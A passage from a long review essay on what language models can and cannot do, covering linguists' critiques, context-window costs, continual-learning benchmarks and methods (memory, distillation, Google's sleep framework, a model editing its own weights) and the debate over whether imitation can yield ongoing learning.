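None of this has settled what the models' success means for the study of language. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), the two linguists argue that models don't replace theories of grammar but do learn real grammatical structure without anyone building in the rules. They regard this as a middle position. The journal printed the article with 25 commentaries, several of them fierce.

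Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong call language models "useless for linguistics". In their view, human language is a mental system that builds hierarchical structures of thought, whereas a model can only ever calculate probabilities over strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald answer that this confuses what a system learns from with what it can learn. Children learn from sound waves, and nobody concludes that they know only acoustics. The reply is convincing about what models can learn, because Bolhuis and his colleagues offer no proof that training on strings rules out learning hierarchy. Experiments are needed to show whether a given model has learned it.

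Another complaint concerns "impossible languages", artificial languages with rules that no human language has, such as English with part of each sentence reversed. Bowers and Mitchell say that models learn several of these about as easily as real English, while children supposedly could not. Futrell and Mahowald reply that in the main study every impossible variant was harder for the model than English, and that in one experiment people learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real one. If Bowers and Mitchell are right, models learn differently from children, but that would not make the models' English any worse.

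Murphy, Morosi, Leivada and Nevins deny that models have mastered syntax. In one prompt from an earlier paper, Murphy and colleagues define "glart" as both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, then ask whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who weren't sure of the answer themselves, gave the prompt to Claude Opus 4.6. The model gave the intended answer and added that it might change if the verb's subject were whoever is pleased, as with the English verb "like". Futrell and Mahowald admit that a single prompt proves little, but the example shows how far some of the tests have moved from everyday language.

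The commentary that matters most for human-level language is by three linguists in Iceland, Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson, who point out that nearly all the celebrated results are for English. They tested the best models of 2024 on a basic rule of Icelandic. In "she is a good doctor", for example, the adjective has to be masculine because the Icelandic word for doctor is masculine, even though the doctor is a woman. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model was 57% accurate and almost all the others did worse than chance, often because they matched the adjective's gender to the subject.

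This is a real failure on a self-contained task. The rule has no exceptions in the text collection the linguists searched, and children learn it. A shortage of Icelandic text may explain part of the failure, and that part would be a barrier of degree or cost. The largest online collection has about 2.6 billion words, while English-language models train on trillions. But 2.6 billion words is still over a hundred times what an Icelandic child hears, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation (a later section discusses why models need so much text).

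### Lappin's comparison

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews experiments that compare people and models. He concludes that models often equal or beat people at linguistic tasks, but process language differently and write less coherent and less original stories than people do.

Research on grammar gives a good reason not to declare barriers too early. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early transformer, on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". The models almost always chose the right verb when "near the cabinet" was left out, but did worse than chance when it was included. They seemed unable to handle nested structure. Lampinen then noticed that people in such experiments received instructions, while the models had received none. He gave Chinchilla two example sentences first,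 and even a version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people. The deficit was gone, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new prompt and how much from the new model.

Ilinykh and colleagues compared 60 stories that people wrote about sequences of film images with stories by five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o. They combined several measures of coherence, such as whether characters persist from sentence to sentence, into one score. People averaged 0.50 and the best models 0.45. With a longer prompt, the scores were 0.48 and 0.46. The difference is small, and some of it may come from how the models handle images.

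The human stories were also much harder to predict. For one of the models used to measure this, the next token in a human story was about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely options, compared with three or four in the model-written stories. Lappin suggests that this may reflect greater originality, but random text is also hard to predict, and the experiment didn't measure which stories readers preferred.

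His case on reasoning is weaker because the models are old. He cites a test of inference from scientific text in which experts scored 89, non-experts 80 and the best model, RoBERTa from 2019, 77. The planning experiments tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 but no humans for comparison. These results can't support a general conclusion about what models can do in late 2026.

### Which deficits are left?

The comprehension puzzles and nested sentences would once have been on this list. The deficits below are still on record, but none of the experiments tested a model from the second half of 2026, so some may already be gone.

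- Rejecting ungrammatical English when asked. ChatGPT-4 managed about 67% in 2023, less than people did. This had shrunk, since ChatGPT-3.5 did no better than chance.
- Icelandic agreement. The best model of 2024 scored 57% on a rule that native speakers almost never get wrong. Ármannsson and colleagues tested only one generation of models, so there is no trend to report.
- Reading disguised words. Leivada, Montero and colleagues describe an experiment in which digits replaced letters, as in "3e resigned 3is job". People were almost perfect with either two or three different substitutions, while models got worse with three and sometimes produced gibberish. Whether newer models do better is unknown.
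- Coherence in stories. People led by 0.05 with a short prompt and 0.02 with a long one. There is no sign of improvement with newer models here, as GPT-4o, from 2024, scored higher than the more recent Claude 4.5.
- Predictable prose. Human stories were less predictable than the models' stories whichever of three models did the measuring. The experiment didn't track this across generations, and it is debatable whether it counts as a deficit at all.

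## How far have longer context and continual learning been solved?

Neither had been solved by December 2026, though both have advanced considerably since Philosophy Bear's essay. A model can take in about ten novels at a time, which is ample for most written tasks but only a fraction of what an employee reads and does in a year. Software can also record a model's past experience and put the record back into its context, which gives the model some benefit from that experience. Storing experience in the weights is harder, and so far researchers have managed it mostly with small models and small amounts of material.

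### What a longer context costs

Attention compares tokens in pairs. For every token, an attention unit computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Suppose the model has reached "them" in "Ana found her gloves and picked them up". The unit multiplies the query for "them" by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for how well the two match. In a well-trained model, "gloves" gets a high score. The unit then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values, so "them" takes in information mostly from "gloves".

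Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons and a text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many. The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to length, so attention accounts for a small part of the total for a short text and most of it for a very long one.

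Long contexts also take a lot of memory. The software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. If a model has 80 layers and keeps 1,024 numbers per key and 1,024 per value in each layer, at two bytes per number, each token takes about 330 kilobytes. A single user's conversation of a million tokens then takes about 330 gigabytes.

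Some designs avoid computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Qwen3.5, the family of open models used in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), combines ordinary attention layers with "linear attention" layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size instead of every key and value. Computation in these layers grows only in proportion to length, but the summary has to lose detail as the text gets longer.

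Epoch AI found that context windows were growing 30-fold a year, a rate that would take them from a million tokens to 10 billion in under three years. Advertised sizes don't seem to have kept growing that fast. In 2025, Interconnects put Claude and Gemini at a million tokens or more and GPT-5 at 400,000. In January 2026, Transformer reported that several companies offered 1 to 2 million, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, by then an old flagship, had already reached 2 million. Cost may be limiting window sizes more than technology. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but chose not to release it because it cost too much to run.

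How much context a job needs depends on how you record it. A working year of 2,000 hours comes to 3.6 billion tokens if you record it as screenshots, at Epoch AI's figure of 500 tokens a second. If text is enough, Epoch AI estimates that a person's reading and thinking come to about 100,000 tokens a day, or roughly 35 million a year. The text estimate is the relevant one for written work, and it is only about 20 to 35 times larger than the context windows available in early 2026.

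### Why a model may use less than it accepts

A model with a million-token context window can accept a million tokens, but it may not use them well, partly because of how attention is computed.

Suppose only one earlier token matters and its score is 10, while every other token scores 0. Each token's weight is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score, so the relevant token gets about 22,000 times the weight of any other. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it gets 96% of the total weight. In a text of a million, it gets only 2%, because there are about a thousand times as many irrelevant tokens. To get back to 96%, its score would have to rise to about 17. A model can learn to produce larger gaps between scores, and real models have many attention units working together. But they have to learn this from texts in which a detail near the beginning decides what comes hundreds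 of pages later, and there are few such texts.

Long contexts also fill up with the model's own mistakes. Epoch AI cites Vending-Bench, a test in which models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before the context window is full. In long chats, models can return to earlier errors so often that users give up and start a new chat.

Measurements from 2026 are mixed. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) kept the whole history of a series of related tasks in the model's context. The models relied too much on the latest tasks and too little on older ones that were still relevant. At the point where conditions changed, GPT-5.4 showed almost no benefit from earlier lessons, although they were in its context.

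A drop in success on longer jobs is harder to interpret. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested small models on chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model completed 60% of one-step chains, 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. Compounding errors could account for the entire decline, even if the model didn't lose track as its history grew, because a chain counts as completed only if every step succeeds. If each step had a 60% chance of success regardless of the chain's length, the model would have completed 22% of the three-step chains and fewer than 1% of the ten-step ones, both lower than its actual results.

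*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive result, a model that got almost perfect scores on BABILong at up to 10 million tokens. In BABILong, models must answer questions by combining simple facts scattered through a huge amount of irrelevant text. The researchers fine-tuned their model for the test, but some of the large models they compared it with, such as GPT-4, were not fine-tuned for it. The result shows that a model can find and combine simple facts at that length, which is much easier than understanding a long argument.

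One reasonable standard is that the context problem is solved for a given job when a model is about as accurate with all the text the job generates as with a few pages of it, at a price somebody will pay. Models are close to meeting that standard for finding simple facts, but not for months of work. Still, nothing here suggests a fundamental barrier. A 10-million-token window existed years ago, and its cost kept it off the market.

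### Forgetting, and its opposite

Continual learning, by contrast, is difficult because of how networks learn. A network with two weights, a and b, shows why catastrophic forgetting happens. Suppose the first task requires a + b to equal 2, and training has set both weights to 1. Training the network next on only a second task, which requires a to equal 3, raises a to 3 but leaves b at 1, because b has no effect on the second task's error. The sum is now 4, so the network can no longer do the first task.

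The network could have learned both tasks. Setting a to 3 and b to −1 satisfies them together, and training on a mixture of the two would have found that solution. The network forgot the first task because nothing in the second round of training penalised errors on it.

The oldest remedy for forgetting is therefore to keep replaying old examples along with new ones. According to one theory, the hippocampus does something similar in the brain. It stores an experience quickly and then replays it to the slower-learning cortex, mixed in with others. Replay becomes impractical when there are many old examples, so researchers have also tried protecting the weights that matter most to earlier tasks, or choosing weight changes that interfere least with those tasks.

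A network can also show loss of plasticity, meaning that earlier training makes it worse at learning anything new. Even if it remembers everything, a network that can no longer learn fails at continual learning as much as one that forgets.

Andrew Lampinen, whose two-example prompt overturned the result on nested sentences, thinks the field has focused on the wrong problems. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, he points out that developers already train language models in a series of very different stages, which wouldn't work if forgetting or loss of plasticity were severe in large models. He gives two main reasons why it does work. Wider networks have more room, so the changes required by different tasks overlap less. Pre-trained networks also forget less than networks trained from scratch, an advantage that increases with size. Even when a network seems to have lost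 a task, much of the knowledge often remains in its earlier layers, and retraining the output layers can recover it.

This is a good argument against the word "catastrophic", but developers choose those stages carefully and can mix in old material. A model that keeps learning while in use would go through thousands of stages that nobody had planned. Transformer also mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated models with newer text, using different models, learning rates and training methods. The versions that learned more new answers also lost more old ones. The two amounts were close to equal, though some versions still gained more than they lost.

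Lampinen considers cumulative learning unsolved. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but still can't be relied on to learn an entirely new field as efficiently as you'd expect from that experience.

### Learning by keeping notes

The simplest approach works like the "memory" features of chatbots. The system saves notes on each task, or a full record of it, and retrieves whatever seems relevant to the next one. This can't overwrite the model's original knowledge. The hard part becomes choosing what to save and finding it again at the right moment.

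Asawa and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how much systems like this learn. Its six kinds of task include forecasting disease outbreaks, playing poker and working in an unfamiliar codebase. In another, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and prices stored in different formats. It may use up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. An agent that remembers what the tables mean should need fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so the agent also has to notice what it knows that is out of date.

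A strong model might score well on this without learning anything, so they run every system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on each question. The normalised gain is

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system's gain from memory was about 25% of the points it missed without memory. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%.

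| System | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves ten saved memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
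| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad kept by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepads and the playbook, but Mem0 tied with it when both used GPT-5.4. The full history also benefits from short sequences, which have only tens of tasks and mostly fit in the context window. A model that had worked at a job for a year would have to drop some of its history.

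Gains also varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. Claude Code captured 65% of the available gain in sales forecasting and 44% in the database task. The top system learned almost nothing from poker, the codebase or a set of epidemiological studies. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. A stronger model did not clearly help, since Opus 4.7 gained no more than Sonnet 4.6.

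*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) reports more recent scores. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one, a chip engineer compares two versions of a processor design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts a fix, gets it through a security review and writes up the faults for customers. The models' weights stay fixed, but agents keep their notes and skills from one task to the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra, running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 33.2% of the levels.

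These scores are weaker evidence about learning than the name suggests. A submission passes a level only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items. An agent with a 97% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, would pass a 27-item checklist only 44% of the time. An agent that fails one level also forfeits all the later ones. The results show that agents often fail at long professional jobs, but a lack of learning is only one possible reason. The direct evidence on learning is that telling agents which category of requirement they had failed and letting them try again raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

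Other designers have tried to isolate learning by controlling the order of tasks. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, object that earlier benchmarks often combine tasks with little analysis of how they relate. They construct sequences in coding, research and language reasoning to test whether an agent can reuse and combine earlier lessons without interference from irrelevant experience. *ContinualSkillBench* orders 100 connected tasks by difficulty in each of five fields. Working through them in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely between models and fields.

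### Learning by changing the weights

A popular way to limit forgetting during fine-tuning is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *Transformer* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes, but turning the book into a motorcycle manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

Another method is distillation, which means training one network to match another's predictions. To make a lesson permanent, a developer can show the model the lesson in its context, record the model's predictions, and then train it to make the same predictions without the lesson. Developers can also use distillation to protect old knowledge, by penalising the model during training if its predictions drift too far from those of an earlier version.

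*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, and the best method depended on what was changing.

When the model learned three unrelated skills in turn (using tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions), distillation from its previous version did best and was the only method that left all three scores at or above their starting points. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain when the biology questions began.

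The methods ranked differently when the task was to update facts. The researchers took facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested whether the model could learn them without damaging its knowledge of facts that had stayed the same. Distillation, which had preserved skills well, cut the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. GEPA was best at the new facts but also did some harm to the unchanged ones. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers gained a modest 1.6 points on average and preserved the unchanged facts better.

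Reinforcement learning then did badly at predicting from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise, a task where the right answer is largely noise, while distillation reached about 62% on future years. No method did well on every task, at least in a model of this size. Lampinen's argument implies that a larger model should have less interference, but the study didn't test that.

### Sleep and nested learning

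An ordinary transformer keeps information either in its context, which it soon loses, or in its weights, which stay fixed after training. Google's nested learning, from November 2025, adds levels in between. Hope, a model built this way, passes information through a chain of blocks that update their weights on different schedules. The fast blocks learn new material while the slow ones retain what was learned earlier.

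Behrouz and colleagues add a "sleep" phase, which Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented to a wider audience in October 2026. It has two steps:

1. **Consolidation.** The model unlocks unused weights in a slower block and trains the enlarged network to reproduce what the smaller one had learned. New knowledge gets new space, so it does less damage to the old.
2. **Dreaming.** The model writes practice texts about the new material, and a separate copy trains on each of them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the texts that made a copy better, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

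In one test, the model read a passage and later answered questions about it without seeing it again. It got 31.9% right with no training on the passage and 33.4% after plain fine-tuning. SEAL, an earlier method in which the model also writes its own training text, reached 46.7%, and Google's sleep method reached 48.9%. Without dreaming, the step in which the model practises on text it wrote itself, sleep's score dropped to 35.7%. With 200 passages at once, sleep scored 46.2% and SEAL 43.2%. So most of the improvement over fine-tuning comes from practising on self-written text, which SEAL already did, and the rest of Google's design adds a few points.

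The results on forgetting are more striking. The researchers gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pre-training, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained, but the version of Hope with three stages of consolidation translated both languages almost as well as when it had learned each alone. Sleep also solved 80% of a set of abstract visual puzzles, against 72.5% for SEAL, but the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had first removed those that were unsolvable under standard conditions.

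All of these experiments used small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters. Bing Liu, the textbook author, told Transformer that nested learning was probably just making models "forget a little bit less". The language result is better than that, but learning two languages is still far less than learning from years of experience. A method that works by unlocking new weights will also eventually need a bigger network.

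### Models that edit themselves

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues let a model change its own weights without training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its weights, a place to run code, its graded answers to practice math problems and a limited number of test runs. They blocked all the usual training tools. The model could inspect its internal activity, write new values for some weights and check whether the edited version did better.

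In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems before each decision, the model withdrew its edit. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

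The researchers present this as a step towards models that never stop learning. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens, but it taught the model no mathematics. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it hit the limit. The fix is useful, and it is remarkable that the model found it, but this is closer to tuning than to learning from experience. Each session also started again from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on one another.

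The same model repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had replaced some weights with noise. The damaged copy solved none of the problems, and the repaired copy solved 33%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. The model correctly identified the damaged part but also altered 19 undamaged ones. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged part, accuracy rose to 55%.

### Bottleneck or systems problem?

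Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for the importance of continual learning in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these short tasks with text in and text out, and was bothered most by their failure to improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but he had no way to give a model that kind of experience.

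Patel compares it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. However good the instructions become, nobody learns the saxophone by reading them. He concedes that models do adapt within a session. Their suggestions improve after he has rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but the improvement is gone by the end of the session. Summaries don't preserve enough of what the model learned. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

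Nathan Lambert replied in Interconnects that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He saw no reason for models to learn the way people do, just as an airliner doesn't have to fly like a bird. He thought nobody had yet given a model the full context of a job. Everything he had published, for example, would come to only about 500,000 tokens and already fit in a context window, but he had never tried giving it to a model. He expected models to handle context better in 2026 and, in 2027, to learn in context in a way that would feel like rapid adaptation.

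Lambert was right that keeping the history in context is a strong method, since it performed best in Asawa and colleagues' tests. But the same tests give reason to doubt his claim that scaling will supply the rest "for free", because models with the relevant history in context still captured only about a quarter of the available gain. His forecast for 2027 may still come true. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic went further and predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, which looks too optimistic given the October exam results.

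The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel, took a position between them. People at work notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and he thought reinforcement learning could do much the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own success and learn less from each example, but he considered both to be differences of degree that were already shrinking (a later section discusses whether the slower learning points to a deeper fault). He also doubted that learning was the main limit in most work. He thought that in software engineering, models in 2025 more often failed because they got confused.

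Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to training a model and then freezing it. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with him and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab. The two argue that the world is so much more complex than any machine that a machine's picture of it will always be an approximation that needs updating. If so, no amount of pre-training removes the need to keep learning. Sutton also doubts that imitating people yields real learning, a claim discussed in the next section.

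Sutton is optimistic about forgetting, however. He calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units to new random values, so that some units are always ready to learn. This directly treats loss of plasticity. It is less clear how it would stop new training from overwriting units that are in use, and nobody has shown it doing so in a large language model. Sutton may be right that forgetting can be cured, but his claim is still a prediction.

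### How near is a solution?

A fair standard for continual learning would be that a system improves over months of varied work about as much as a capable person would from the same experience, and keeps its old abilities. It shouldn't matter whether the knowledge is stored in weights or notes, provided the system uses it when it should.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests six aspects of continual learning on news, software changes and users' personal histories. Suppose a town's mayor resigns and her deputy takes over. A system that has learned this should name the new mayor and stop naming the old one. It should recognise him when somebody mentions "the former deputy", and combine the news with what it already knew, such as which party he belongs to. It should address a letter to the right person without being reminded, and admit that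 it doesn't know who the new deputy is. The researchers found systematic failures both in systems that retrieve the new information and in systems trained on it.

No system comes near the full standard. The longest tests last for tens or hundreds of tasks, and most compare AI systems with one another or with versions of themselves without memory, so it isn't clear how much a person would have learned from the same material. The successes come from separate methods. One preserves two languages, another updates facts, and a third gets better at querying a database.

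This can't be a barrier in principle for neural networks in general, because the example with two weights had a solution that kept both tasks. For models with frozen weights, the evidence favours a barrier of method. Changing the training procedure made a large difference to models of the same size, whereas Asawa and colleagues detected no difference when they moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. That is only one pair of models, and Lampinen's evidence that scale reduces interference suggests a difference of degree once the weights can change.

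For written tasks, notes and a long context already cover many of the lessons that people can put into words. They work badly for the kind of skill Patel's editors picked up, which nobody has managed to write down.

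## Can a model trained to imitate people also learn as people do?

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text as people would. Since people keep learning, a good enough imitation of a person might keep learning too, even with fixed weights. Sutton doubts this, and other sceptics have argued in detail that it is impossible.

### The argument against imitation

The sceptics' standard example of a learner is the deep Q network, a 2013 program that taught itself to play Atari games. It starts with random weights, and as it plays, a fixed rule adjusts them to make its estimates of future reward more accurate. It ends up playing well without ever seeing an expert play. The sceptics think that someone who spends twenty years in a profession learns in broadly the same way. Each idea builds on earlier ones, and some are new to the world. In their view, no set of notes would let a fifteen-year-old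 skip those years.

Now suppose a transformer watches the network learn the game *Breakout* over a million rounds of training, and learns to predict its next move at every stage. Somebody then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Would it go on improving over the next ten million moves, until it used strategies the network had never shown it? The sceptics say no, for these reasons:

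1. The network improved because its weights changed millions of times, each change building on the ones before.
2. The transformer's weights no longer change. Anything it learns during play has to sit in its context and in the temporary numbers it computes from that context.
3. To keep improving as the network would, the transformer would have to simulate a second network, complete with that network's weights and its rule for changing them.
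4. Training can only find the best imitation that a transformer is able to carry out. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, and would eventually settle on the deep Q network itself. A transformer will settle on something that predicts the moves fairly well without doing the learning.
5. The only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is therefore to carry them out on real weights. Anyone who does that is running the learning procedure, not imitating it.

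The sceptics apply the same reasoning to people. A model can write like someone who has never studied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and like someone a month into a course on it. That doesn't mean the model can learn a month's worth of category theory by itself, let alone spend years building a field that nobody has written about.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is a judgement about what is practical, not a theorem. The sceptics accept that a model can reproduce a few weight updates within its context, but they don't calculate at what point, between a few updates and several million, this must stop working.

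### How much of this is about imitation?

The narrow case against imitation is only that copying a learner's behaviour doesn't give a model the learner's ability to go on learning. The argument for this has surprisingly little to do with imitation, because a transformer with frozen weights faces the same difficulty however its developers trained it. The argument therefore supports a wider claim, which some sceptics also make, that no training method can put long-term learning into fixed weights. Neither claim implies that language models are stupid or can't surpass people, and neither rules out a system that keeps retraining itself, because its weights change.

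Some sceptics also doubt that a model can learn new concepts from its context, and they illustrate this with linear algebra. They imagine a model whose training text contained no linear algebra, nor anything that depends on it, and which has several textbooks on the subject in its context. You can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A student with the same books would need weeks, but by the end she would easily read sentences that had meant nothing to her, because her brain would have changed. The model's weights would stay the same for every token it wrote, and the sceptics predict that it would fail on any problem that went beyond what the books spell out.

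One reply is that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them. Its context has plenty of room for these, since by the earlier estimate the keys and values for a million tokens come to about 165 billion numbers, as many as the weights of a large model. Sceptics answer that an explanation the model has written is just another textbook page, which it still has to understand afresh. This seems to overlook how much work a page can save when it is written for a reader who already knows certain things. We don't know whether such pages could save enough work for a model to learn linear algebra this way. That depends partly on how much a model can work out before each token, which a later section discusses.

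### Networks that watched others learn

Refuting the argument would require a network with frozen weights that keeps improving over a long stretch of its own experience and arrives at something absent from its training. Matching the teacher it was trained to imitate would not be enough. A cook who has watched a colleague perfect a sauce over twenty attempts may get it right on the second try without having become any better at inventing sauces.

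In the best-known experiment, Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind recorded thousands of learning histories from ordinary reinforcement-learning programs (*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, 2022). They trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. The programs get better over the course of a history, so the transformer should predict better if it works out how they improve. The researchers then froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks, starting with an empty context.

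In a task called Dark Room, the player has 20 moves to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid, and the goal stays in the same place across attempts. The frozen transformer improved with each attempt until it played almost perfectly, while a second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to learn. In a gambling game with ten levers, the good levers were usually odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test, but the first transformer still did nearly as well as the procedure it had copied. In the grid tasks and a three-dimensional maze, it needed less experience than the procedures it had copied, though they ended up performing slightly better.

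*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, offers a much simpler explanation for the Dark Room results. There are only 81 possible goals, and a single success reveals which one is right. A player can do well by wandering until it gets a reward and then returning to that spot. The transformer trained on experts never saw an attempt fail, so it had no chance to learn what to do when no reward came.

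The critique is probably right, and some of the experiment's results support it. The grid tests ran for 1,000 attempts, but a context of two to four attempts was enough for near-perfect play. By the end, the transformer could use only what its last few attempts revealed, which falls far short of accumulating knowledge. A harder version hid a key and a door, giving 6,561 combinations. The transformer handled combinations that were mostly new to it, but it had to remember only two places instead of one.

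Longer histories are also hard to train on. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) applies the method to tasks with continuous movements, using a different kind of network. Researchers have to thin out the recorded histories to keep the computation from rising steeply, but thinning them too much makes learning in context unstable.

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) ran a more ambitious test in *Vintix II*, with 209 training tasks in ten areas, including robot hands, driving and heating buildings. They had found that scaling up DeepMind's method gave limited results on new tasks, so they instead trained a network to predict an expert's next action from a shuffled sample of experience in the task. They tested it with fixed weights on 46 new tasks, on a scale where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches the expert. With 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations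 in its context, it scored 102 in driving, 92 in managing buildings and 78 in managing a city's energy use. In eight of the ten areas, it did about as well when it started with an empty context and had to rely on its own experience.

These tasks are far more varied than finding a spot on a grid, and the result shows that one frozen network can adapt to many tasks. It doesn't show a network learning to learn in the sense the sceptics mean. The new tasks came from the same ten areas, and the training target was always the expert's action, so the network never had to reproduce how the expert learned. Polubarov and colleagues also acknowledge that the network explores poorly and can't transfer to an entirely new area.

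### New ideas in the context window

The closest experiment to the linear algebra one used talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on English text from before 1931, when digital computers didn't exist. They put example Python programs in the context of talkie and smaller models like it, then asked the models to write new programs. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked.

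The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Scores rose slowly but steadily with scale, though.

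This seems to support the sceptics more than refute them, but the test had flaws. The models were given examples rather than textbooks. Their training text also came from scans of old books that were full of errors, and in separate trials Levine and colleagues found that uncorrected scans gave only 30% of the performance of careful transcriptions for the same amount of computing. Some later material was included too, since talkie has learned about the United Nations. The slow improvement with scale counts somewhat against the view that fixed weights rule out this kind of learning altogether.

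*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models on words or symbols whose meaning depended entirely on patterns in the context. Open models often encoded the new meanings internally but had trouble using them, and even the best commercial reasoning models tested were unreliable. A possible reason, suggested in the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, is that learning in context mostly recombines ideas a model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones.

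A similar weakness appears outside language. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tested a frozen network that predicts what happens next in a simple simulated world. When the strength of a force was changed to values absent from the network's training data, 256 observations raised its accuracy from 11.7% to 32.9%. The paper also tested a new rule, under which certain gates block sideways movement. The network's overall accuracy rose, but it got worse at cases where a gate should have stopped an object, often predicting that the object would pass straight through.

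Training can make a difference, though. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) studied small language models that tended to copy the nearest plausible ending instead of applying a definition given in the context. Further training on natural passages that define a term and then use it didn't help, and neither did suppressing the attention that favoured copying. But when synthetic exercises made up 3% of the training text, a model with 1.7 billion parameters stopped preferring the copied ending by the first check. But applying one definition is much easier than learning a field.

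### Do reinforcement learning and retraining get round the problem?

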